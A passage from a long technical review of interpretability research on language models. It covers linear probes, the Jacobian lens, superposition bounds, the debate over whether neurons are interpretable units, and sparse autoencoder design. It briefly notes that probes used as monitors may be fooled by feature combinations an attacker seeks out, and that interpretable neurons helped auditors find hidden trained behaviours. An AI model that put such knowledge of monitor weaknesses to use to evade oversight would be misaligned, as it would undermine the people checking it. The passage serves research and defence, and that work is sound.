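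Errors for unseen countries more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to put these countries in the right position relative to others, but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because the model could be using overlapping regional features that cross national borders. The evidence for time is stronger, since leaving out a century barely changed the error for historical figures.

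As with the rotating formality vector, a linear probe can read out dates well even if they don't lie along a straight line inside the model. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curved shapes to activations for the same kinds of names in Llama-2-7B.

### Truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fitted probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on statements about other topics. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, probes fitted on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on claims about what Spanish words mean.

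True sentences are often more probable as text, so a truth probe might have detected probability instead. Negated statements help separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. In the 70B model, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89 for negated statements about translations. Probes fitted to tell probable from improbable nonfactual text did worse than chance on datasets with this reversal, so the truth probes must have used something other than probability.

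However, the direction changed across layers. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions then became roughly perpendicular, and they aligned only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark also used only uncontroversial statements, so their results can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

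### Hierarchies of concepts

Results are similar for newer models and more structured concepts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The method uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of a later activation changes in response to a small change in each entry of an earlier one. Averaging the Jacobian over examples gives a linear map from the activation for "Osaka" to the one for "Japan". Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction that places in Japan should share.

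They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for example on Asia and Africa after fitting on the other continents. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction with the largest dot product identified the right parent for 93% of organisations, 89% of people, 72% of organisms, 68% of locations and 52% of research topics. The figures cover only items the model had placed correctly in a multiple-choice question, so gaps in its knowledge don't fully explain the errors. The maps worked best with 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand, so "linear" here means a subspace of moderate size, which is a looser claim than one direction for the whole hierarchy.

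### Reading activations as words

All of these probes need someone to choose a concept and label examples of it. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), instead gives a readout for every token in the vocabulary. For each layer, the researchers computed the Jacobian from an activation there to the final-layer activations at the same token and all later ones. They averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix *J* per layer, and the lens applies it to an activation *h* as follows:

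lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*J h*)).

Here norm is the model's rescaling step, *U* is its table of unembedding vectors, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The lens in effect replaces all the remaining layers with a single linear map. A Jacobian computed on one prompt reflects both a concept's general tendency to appear in the output and how the concept is used in that prompt. Averaging across prompts is meant to keep only the general tendency.

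Each row of the product *UJ* is a direction for one token, so apart from the rescaling, the lens is a large set of linear probes. Their weights come from the model's own computations rather than from labelled examples, so the probes can't have learned the concepts from labels.

Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the main ones repeated on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider component with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku and 70% in both Sonnet and Opus. One of the invited commentaries, by Neel Nanda, replicates some of the findings on a model with public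 weights.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to a middle activation, which is equivalent to treating *J* as the identity. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens still gives readable output in earlier ones. In roughly the first third of the network, its output is also mostly noise. It covers only concepts that a single token can name, and at any layer the lens directions active at one time account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The results show that some of a model's intermediate conclusions can be read out linearly, but they provide little evidence about how the rest are represented.

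### Why linear readouts might arise

*Toy Models of Superposition* argues that representing features along directions is efficient because later layers can pick up a feature with one weighted sum. This argument applies throughout the network.

For the last layer there is also a mathematical argument. Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from the same log-odds formula as Park and colleagues, with final activation λ and unembeddings γ. Suppose the odds of "queen" over "king" equal the odds of "woman" over "man" in every context. Then

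λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ·(γ(woman) − γ(man))

for every λ the model produces. If these activations span the whole space, the two differences must be the same vector, and gender has a constant direction.

Real text does not meet this condition. In an article about chess, for example, the odds of "queen" over "king" have nothing to do with gender. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument based on training. In a simplified version of the task, they hold the activations fixed and adjust only the unembeddings by gradient descent, the standard training method of repeated small corrections. They prove that this favours unembeddings with linear concepts, but training an actual model changes the activations too.

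Neither argument explains why the clearest linear structure so often appears in the middle layers, because the proof covers only the last layer and the efficiency argument applies to almost all layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six properties, including hallucination and sycophancy, in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. They also note that the nonlinear representations found so far were most often in the last layer.

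Concepts may fade in the last layers partly because those layers are mainly involved in producing the next token. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the Jacobian lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, but in the final layers it showed the next piece of the word Claude was copying. This could explain why a concept fades, but not why it was linear in earlier layers. Some concepts also don't fade. Probes for place and time improve through the first half of Llama-2's layers and then level off, and the Othello probe stays at 99% or above through the last four layers.

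### Facts that training repeats

The training data may determine which concepts are represented linearly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined 24 factual relations, such as country to capital. For each relation, they built a linear map from the activation for the subject ("France") to the final activation that produces the object ("Paris"), by averaging Jacobians over eight examples. They mainly scored each map by how often an edit based on it made the model switch to another object, for instance saying that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet.

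The score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text. In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the average score was above 0.9 for relations whose pairs appeared together an average of about 1,000 times or more. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a model of similar size, and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds also held for early versions of the models, so how often a model has seen the pairs seems to matter more than how far it is through training.

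Stars and their constellations are an exception to the usual link between knowing a fact and representing it linearly. These pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. The model evidently recalls these facts in a way that one linear map does not capture well.

The frequency result is a correlation across three models. Nobody changed the training data to test whether the linear maps would appear or vanish, and the score also rises with the model's accuracy on a relation. Still, the result suggests that a probe's success on common facts is weak evidence about rare ones.

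### Readable but unused

Even in the untrained Othello network, a linear probe classified about 73% of squares correctly, although 93% of that network's top moves were illegal. Some information about the moves remains after random matrices scramble it.

An intervention may fail simply because it used the wrong vector. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along their truth directions to make the 13B model treat false translations as true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete success. Among probes fitted on statements about cities, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although they were about equally accurate as classifiers. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel out overlapping features, like the reader in the cat example. A successful intervention can also mislead. The difference of means between probable and improbable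 text scored 0.70, despite being a poor classifier of truth.

Sakata and colleagues found a gap between how well directions identified a concept and how well they changed the model's answers, and its size varied by model and subject. In Qwen3 14B, their directions identified an organism's parent category 80% of the time, but swapping them changed the model's answer as intended in only 12% of cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions fitted on one kind of hierarchy could often classify items from another, but interventions with them mostly failed.

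The Jacobian lens provides a cleaner case, because the same intervention worked on two tasks but not on a third. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" whether they asked it to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When they replaced the "Spanish" component with "French", Claude called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It must have relied on some other representation of the language for that task.

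## Superposition, and the case that neurons are the units

A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, large models store far more features than that, and the resulting overlap does little harm. This hypothesis is the main reason researchers train dictionaries to find a model's features instead of studying the model's own components. In late 2026, several groups argued that researchers had applied the hypothesis in the wrong place.

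### The argument for superposition

A large language model can continue text about hundreds of thousands of people, places and products, and handle grammar, tone and several programming languages, with a residual stream of a few thousand dimensions. Nobody has counted the model's features, and the count depends on what one calls a feature, but it would have to be surprisingly small for each feature to have its own dimension.

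Almost all of these features are absent from any given text. A paragraph about mortgage rates is unlikely to involve the Golden Gate Bridge, the rules of cricket or the Python programming language. This sparsity matters because two features with overlapping directions interfere with each other only when both are present.

Overlap between directions can also be very slight when a space has many dimensions. In a plane, two directions can be perpendicular, but any third line comes within 45 degrees of one of them. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or 0.016, so they are about 89 degrees apart.

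A proof by Garg and colleagues helps estimate how many nearly orthogonal directions a space can hold. If we draw *m* random directions in *d* dimensions, the chance that some pair has a cosine above *μ* in absolute value is at most about *m*² exp(−*dμ*²/2). With 4,096 dimensions, about 20,000 random directions have at least an even chance of keeping all their cosines below 0.1. If we allow cosines up to 0.2, the number rises above 10¹⁷.

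### What the overlap costs

Suppose a text has 100 active features, each with strength 1 and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. Measuring along one of them gives 1 from the feature itself plus 99 errors of about 1/64 each, some positive and some negative. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.5 and drown out the signal. Random errors mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

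√100 × 1/64 ≈ 0.16.

The reading is therefore about 1 ± 0.16 if the feature is present and 0 ± 0.16 if it is absent. That is good enough for a single probe. But a model that has to keep a million features apart gets a million chances to be wrong. If a reading above 0.5 counts as "present", the errors work out as follows:

| Active features | Typical noise | Absent features, out of a million, that read as present |
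|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | about 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 |
| 200 | 0.22 | about 12,000 |
| 400 | 0.31 | about 55,000 |

With 100 active features, the false alarms already outnumber the real features seven to one. The case for superposition therefore depends heavily on how sparse the features are, which nobody knows for a large model. The calculation is only a baseline, because training may not place features at random. For instance, it could keep features that often occur together further apart.

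### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition at all. Their small network squeezes a list of artificial features *x* into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild the list:

*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers chose how often each feature was present and how much it counted towards the network's error.

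In one experiment, the network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

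The simplest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why this is useful. Suppose the network stores one feature as +1 and the other as −1, with *b* = 0. Then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). For the features (0.8, 0), the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right. For (0.8, 0.5), they are 0.3 and 0, so both are wrong.

When two features share one dimension, the average squared error is *p*²/3 if each feature is present with probability *p* and, when present, has a random strength between 0 and 1. If the network instead uses the dimension for only one feature and always outputs 0 for the other, the error is *p*/3. At *p* = 0.1, sharing the dimension cuts the error by a factor of ten.

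Sharing works only because ReLU removes the negative output. Without ReLU, feature values of 0.8 and 0 would give outputs of 0.8 and −0.8. As expected, a purely linear version of the network did not use superposition.

Elhage and colleagues also found that features switch abruptly between being stored and not stored as sparsity changes, which they compare to a phase change in physics. In larger versions of the networks, features formed triangles and tetrahedra. The networks could also do some simple computation on features in superposition. These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition when there are many sparse features, but they don't show that a language model is in that situation.

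### Storing features and reading them

How many dimensions does a model need if later layers have to read its features with weighted sums? Garg and colleagues answer this with a model that has *m* possible features and *d* dimensions. A list *z* gives the strength of every feature in a text, from −1 to 1, and at most *k* of the strengths are not zero. Feature *i* has a writing vector *a*ᵢ and a reader *b*ᵢ. The matrix *A* has the writing vectors as its columns, so the activation is *Az*. The features count as linearly readable if

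|*b*ᵢ·*Az* − *z*ᵢ| < *ε*

for every feature and every possible *z*, where *ε* is the largest error allowed.

If the decoder can be nonlinear, a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, says that

*d* = O(*k* log(*m*/*k*))

dimensions are enough. The O means "at most a constant times". The decoder considers every list of strengths that would produce the observed activation and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. It recovers the strengths exactly, but no weighted sum can do this.

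For linear readers, Garg and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound:

*d* = O_ε(*k*² log *m*) is enough, and *d* = Ω_ε((*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*)) is necessary.

Here Ω means "at least a constant times", and the subscript means that the constant depends on *ε*. For a million features with at most 100 active, the three expressions come to about 920 for nonlinear decoding, 138,000 for the upper linear bound and 20,000 for the lower linear bound. These figures leave out the constants, so they are not actual numbers of dimensions. Even with linear reading, *m* appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of features a model can store still grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

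The *k*² comes from the worst case, in which all *k* active features shift a reading in the same direction. To keep the total error below *ε*, each feature can then contribute at most *ε*/*k*. Keeping the cosines between *m* random directions below *μ* takes a number of dimensions proportional to log *m*/*μ*², so setting *μ* = *ε*/*k* gives an upper bound proportional to *k*² log *m*/*ε*².

The proof of the lower bound uses a table of the dot products between every reader and every writing vector. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 and all the others close to 0. A table this close to the identity matrix needs a high rank, the number of independent rows, but its rank can't exceed *d*. If *d* is too small, some reader picks up an error of more than *ε*/*k* from each of at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of these errors have the same sign, so in a text with exactly those features,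 they add up to more than *ε*.

In most texts the errors mostly cancel, as in the earlier calculation, leaving noise of about √(*k*/*d*). Keeping this typical noise at a given level takes a number of dimensions proportional to *k*, not *k*². A model that can tolerate mistakes on unusual combinations of features may therefore need far fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. A probe used as a monitor can tolerate fewer of these mistakes, because an attacker may look for those combinations.

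Adding a constant and applying a ReLU in each reader, as in the toy model, does not significantly increase the number of features. The ReLU lowers the average error in that model, but it does not eliminate the worst case.

The paper also shows that two features' writing vectors can have a high cosine without the features interfering. For example, suppose each feature has a unit vector *c*ᵢ, and these vectors and two more unit vectors, *p* and *q*, are all perpendicular to one another. If the writing vectors are *c*ᵢ + 3*p* and the readers are *c*ᵢ + 3*q*, any two writing vectors have a cosine of 0.9, and a feature's own reader and writing vector have a cosine of only 0.1. Yet every reader gives exactly 1 on its own feature and 0 on all the others. Such arrangements require long vectors. If all readers and writing vectors have length 1 and the errors are tiny, each feature's reader and writing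 vector must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

### Neurons with several meanings

All this concerns directions in general. A neuron is a more concrete candidate for a unit of meaning. It is one of the hidden units in the feed-forward part of a layer, and in many current models it computes a firing strength

*s* = SiLU(*g*·*h*) × (*u*·*h*),

where *h* is the rescaled activation and *g* and *u* are the neuron's two input vectors. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so *g* acts as a gate. The neuron then adds *s* times a fixed output vector *w* to the residual stream. Its firing strength can be positive or negative, and researchers call the two signs its poles.

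Unlike the entries of a residual stream activation, neurons can't be rotated freely. The nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, so replacing neurons with rotated mixtures of them would generally produce a different model. Neurons are therefore an obvious place to look for a model's natural units, if it has any.

Researchers mostly gave up on neurons as the units of representation because many are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several apparently unrelated things. Superposition became the leading explanation. On this account, a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron has to take part in several. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from this view and describes each neuron as contributing to multiple features in ways that depend on context.

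But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in a layer with two neurons. The first neuron fires on both features, although the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. A rotation would align each feature with its own neuron. Features with nonlinear representations can also produce polysemantic neurons.

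### The claim that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence, some of which he had helped produce. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

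Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In the new versions, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. These versions had no more neurons than the original, so if a shortage of neurons had caused the confusion, the confusion should have remained.

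Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Under the superposition hypothesis, one would expect neurons in the smaller versions to mix more unrelated concepts, but they covered broader categories instead. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one had several for particular kinds of car.

Another classic example was a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons. Researchers had thought this stored the feature so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

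For language models, the essay roughly estimates from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also have minor, closely related functions. About 7% do two related things, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models, tools and criteria, so the gap does not measure how much more interpretable newer models are.

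Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The mixture would look arbitrary to someone who hadn't seen how the neuron developed.

The word "related" is the weak point, because a resourceful observer can connect almost any two things. "Do it yourself" and "iy" would probably have counted as unrelated if nobody had watched the neuron develop. The 90% figure also depends on thresholds, as Cammarata acknowledges, especially on how weak a firing still counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. A useful control would be to shuffle the functions of different neurons and measure how often the same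 procedure still classed them as related.

Such controls matter because interpretability methods can find patterns where there are none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

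*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from another image network, AlexNet. It compares AlexNet's neurons with the network's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The neurons accounted for less of what the network does and were harder for people to understand. But AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and lacks later improvements, so the finding may not conflict with Cammarata's.

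### Predicting when a neuron fires

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), put the claim about language models to more demanding tests. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Mixture-of-experts models divide their feed-forward layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

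The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' firings on each pass through the model. This raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from firings above the 97th or below the 3rd percentile of its range. Weak firings, which tend to be the most confusing, therefore seem to matter little.

They then traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later neurons used the result, and grouped firings with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado", and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

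AI agents also ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a vague description such as "American place names" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text.

Simulation was harder. The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong firings with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions merely sounded right.

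Other evidence supports using neurons as units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of a model produced a given output and found that feed-forward neurons were as sparse a set of units as the latents of sparse autoencoders. This weakens one practical argument for dictionaries, that short explanations require them.

However, *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the firings of single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B into several clusters by meaning. For example, one neuron had separate clusters for causation and for the use of prepositions. The findings differ partly because *NeuronScope* groups firings by the meaning of the text, while Tigges and colleagues group them by their causes and effects in the model. Two clusters could therefore belong to the same mode.

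The sparsity result also looks less impressive across a range of models. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. In each of the four families without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
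|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Even the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for a Qwen model leaves out a "shared expert" that handles every token. When inneratom-ai included it and ranked all the neurons together, the same model needed 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but it is not known whether this also applies to the Qwen model.

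Individual neurons may still have clear meanings, but this is of limited practical use because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for each token. The public evidence also comes from open models, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that we can't tell whether these techniques work on lab models whose architectures are secret.

### Judging neurons by what they write

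A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still do the same thing each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool, where the answer is "John the Ripper", and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, where the answer is "John". In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream, although it looks polysemantic from its inputs. An automated description based on those inputs does not mention the name.

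They interpreted the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates a vector into the words it makes more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is direct evidence that a fixed vector can have a stable meaning at different depths, but it covers only the neurons' outputs, not every direction a probe might find.

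Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact, so one could follow how the model recalled it.

These results are limited by the lens, which covers only concepts that a single token can name. A neuron that adjusts sentence structure, for instance, may have no readable output. The lens is also still changing. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that noisy positions in the text had distorted the averages used to compute it, and that a revised version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

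If neurons have stable meanings, they should be useful without further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that made them fire most and the words they promoted. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding their output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model.

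The gap in detection is a reason to keep using probes where labels are available. It also suggests that information about harmfulness is spread over more neurons than the researchers selected, since a trained classifier can combine weak signals from all the neurons.

### What would still be linear

If neurons are the right units, a large part of the linear picture survives. A feed-forward layer with neurons 1, 2, 3 and so on adds

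*s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂ + *s*₃*w*₃ + …

to the residual stream. Each neuron always writes along the same line, a stronger firing writes a longer vector, and the contributions add up. These facts follow from the architecture and hold even in an untrained model. The empirical claim is that the individual terms have meanings people can understand.

Reading is different, because a neuron's firing strength is the product of two weighted sums of the activation, one of which first passes through SiLU. Such a neuron can detect things that no linear probe can. In the Othello example, no weighted sum of "mine or yours" and "black or white to move" gives a disc's colour. But if a neuron read one through its gate and the other through its second input, its output would be positive whenever the disc is black and negative whenever it is white. So good descriptions of neurons would mostly support the claims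 about writing, adding and scaling, but would not show that a fixed probe can read every feature.

The neuron view also allows for superposition in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, which gives about 459,000 output vectors in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues for compression in the stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs it much more, superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Goodfire, using a method that splits a model's weights into separate parts, also found fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there were neurons.

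If this is right, the toy-model experiments are still relevant, but to the residual stream rather than to neurons. It would also still be hard to read a model's workings directly from its weights. Turner and colleagues study "interference weights", connections that exist because two units' vectors overlap in the stream and that are useless or harmful to the model. Even a neuron with a perfectly clear meaning could have many such connections to unrelated neurons.

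Interference also makes it hard to treat each neuron as a separate feature. The largest Gemma 3 model has 5,376 dimensions and needs about 286,000 neurons per token. If these neurons all wrote with equal strength in random directions, the noise in a reading along any one of those directions would be √(286,000/5,376), or about seven times the signal. Real neurons differ in strength, and many presumably write similar vectors that reinforce each other, as expected if several contribute to the same fact. But later layers would then often read the combined effect of a group, so the natural unit in the stream might be a direction that the group shares.

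The dispute therefore matters most for how researchers find the units. On the neuron view, researchers can read the output vectors of feed-forward layers directly from the model's weights. They don't need to train a dictionary, they lose nothing in reconstruction, and any two of them studying the same model start from the same list of neurons. But neurons don't account for what attention adds to the residual stream. A dictionary trained on the stream covers everything in it, including attention's output, and can give one entry to a concept that hundreds of neurons contribute to.

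## Sparse dictionaries built for large models

Researchers set the number of units in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the units themselves are learned during training. Researchers find out what each unit responds to, if anything recognisable, only after training. Since 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team have all built such dictionaries for large models.

### Taking an activation apart and rebuilding it

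Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. Their sparse autoencoder has two parts. Given an activation *h*, the encoder computes a strength for each latent *i*:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is a vector of learned weights and *b*ᵢ a learned constant. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents' directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, plus a constant vector *c*:

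*ĥ* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has entries, to allow for superposition. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …),

averaged over a very large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most latents at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

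The penalty is needed because an activation can usually be split in more than one way. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "mentions a cat" had the direction (1, 0), "happy tone" had (0.6, 0.8) and "formal" had (0, 1). The activation (3.8, 2.4) is 2 units of cat plus 3 of happy, but it is also 3.8 units of cat plus 2.4 of formal. Both splits rebuild it exactly with two latents. The penalty favours the first because its strengths add up to 5.0 instead of 6.2. If the text was in fact formal and not happy, the penalty favours the wrong split. Such exact ties should be rarer in thousands of dimensions, but the penalty still relies on an assumption about what the model's features are like.

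### Keeping the number of active latents small

This penalty also shrinks the strengths. If only one latent is active, with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of *x*, the loss is (*x* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *x* − λ/2. With λ = 1, a true strength of 3 comes out as 2.5, and anything below 0.5 comes out as 0.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI confirmed the effect in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). When they kept the same latents active but recalculated the strengths to give the best reconstruction, the strengths rose on average. They avoided the problem with a rule called top-k, which keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. This removes the need for a penalty, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. The drawback is that every token gets exactly *k* latents, whether it is a comma or the last word of a complicated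 argument.

Google DeepMind's dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models use a third rule, JumpReLU, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ. Strengths above θ stay as they are, and the rest become zero. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.6 gives 0.6, where a ReLU with a constant of −0.5 would give only 0.1. The penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths:

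‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (number of active latents).

The number of active latents changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for adjusting a threshold, and training has to use an approximate one. In most of this work, McDougall and colleagues penalized the squared difference between the count and a target, rather than the count itself.

Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead latents, which Templeton and colleagues defined as latents that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million by starting each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and by training the dead latents to reconstruct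 the part of the activation that the others had missed.

### What the design takes for granted

The decoder builds in addition, scaling and one dimension per feature, which are three of the five claims called "linear representation". The encoder builds in something close to the reading claim, since each latent is a linear probe followed by a threshold. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this, presenting dictionary learning as the natural method for someone who already believes in linear representation and superposition.

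A sparse autoencoder will therefore describe any activations in these terms, even those with a different structure. For the earlier hypothetical model that marks formality by rotating a vector, a dictionary could have one latent each for casual, neutral and formal text. The reconstruction would be perfect and the labels would be accurate, but the dictionary would not show that the three are points on one curve, or that this model does not mark greater formality with a longer vector.

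Low reconstruction error is also weak evidence on its own. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent per token, by having a direction for every possible activation. The error is informative only relative to the dictionary's size and the number of active latents.

Successful labelling or steering is better evidence for linear representation than successful reconstruction, because the labelling and steering results could have gone against the hypothesis. The training objective contains no human concepts, so the latents might have matched nothing that people could describe. In the standard method, training also never runs the model's later layers, so it doesn't guarantee that adding a latent's direction will change the output in the expected way.

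### Labelling the latents

Nobody can study 34 million latents by hand, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The model receives passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A fluent description can easily be wrong, so researchers need to test it on other passages.

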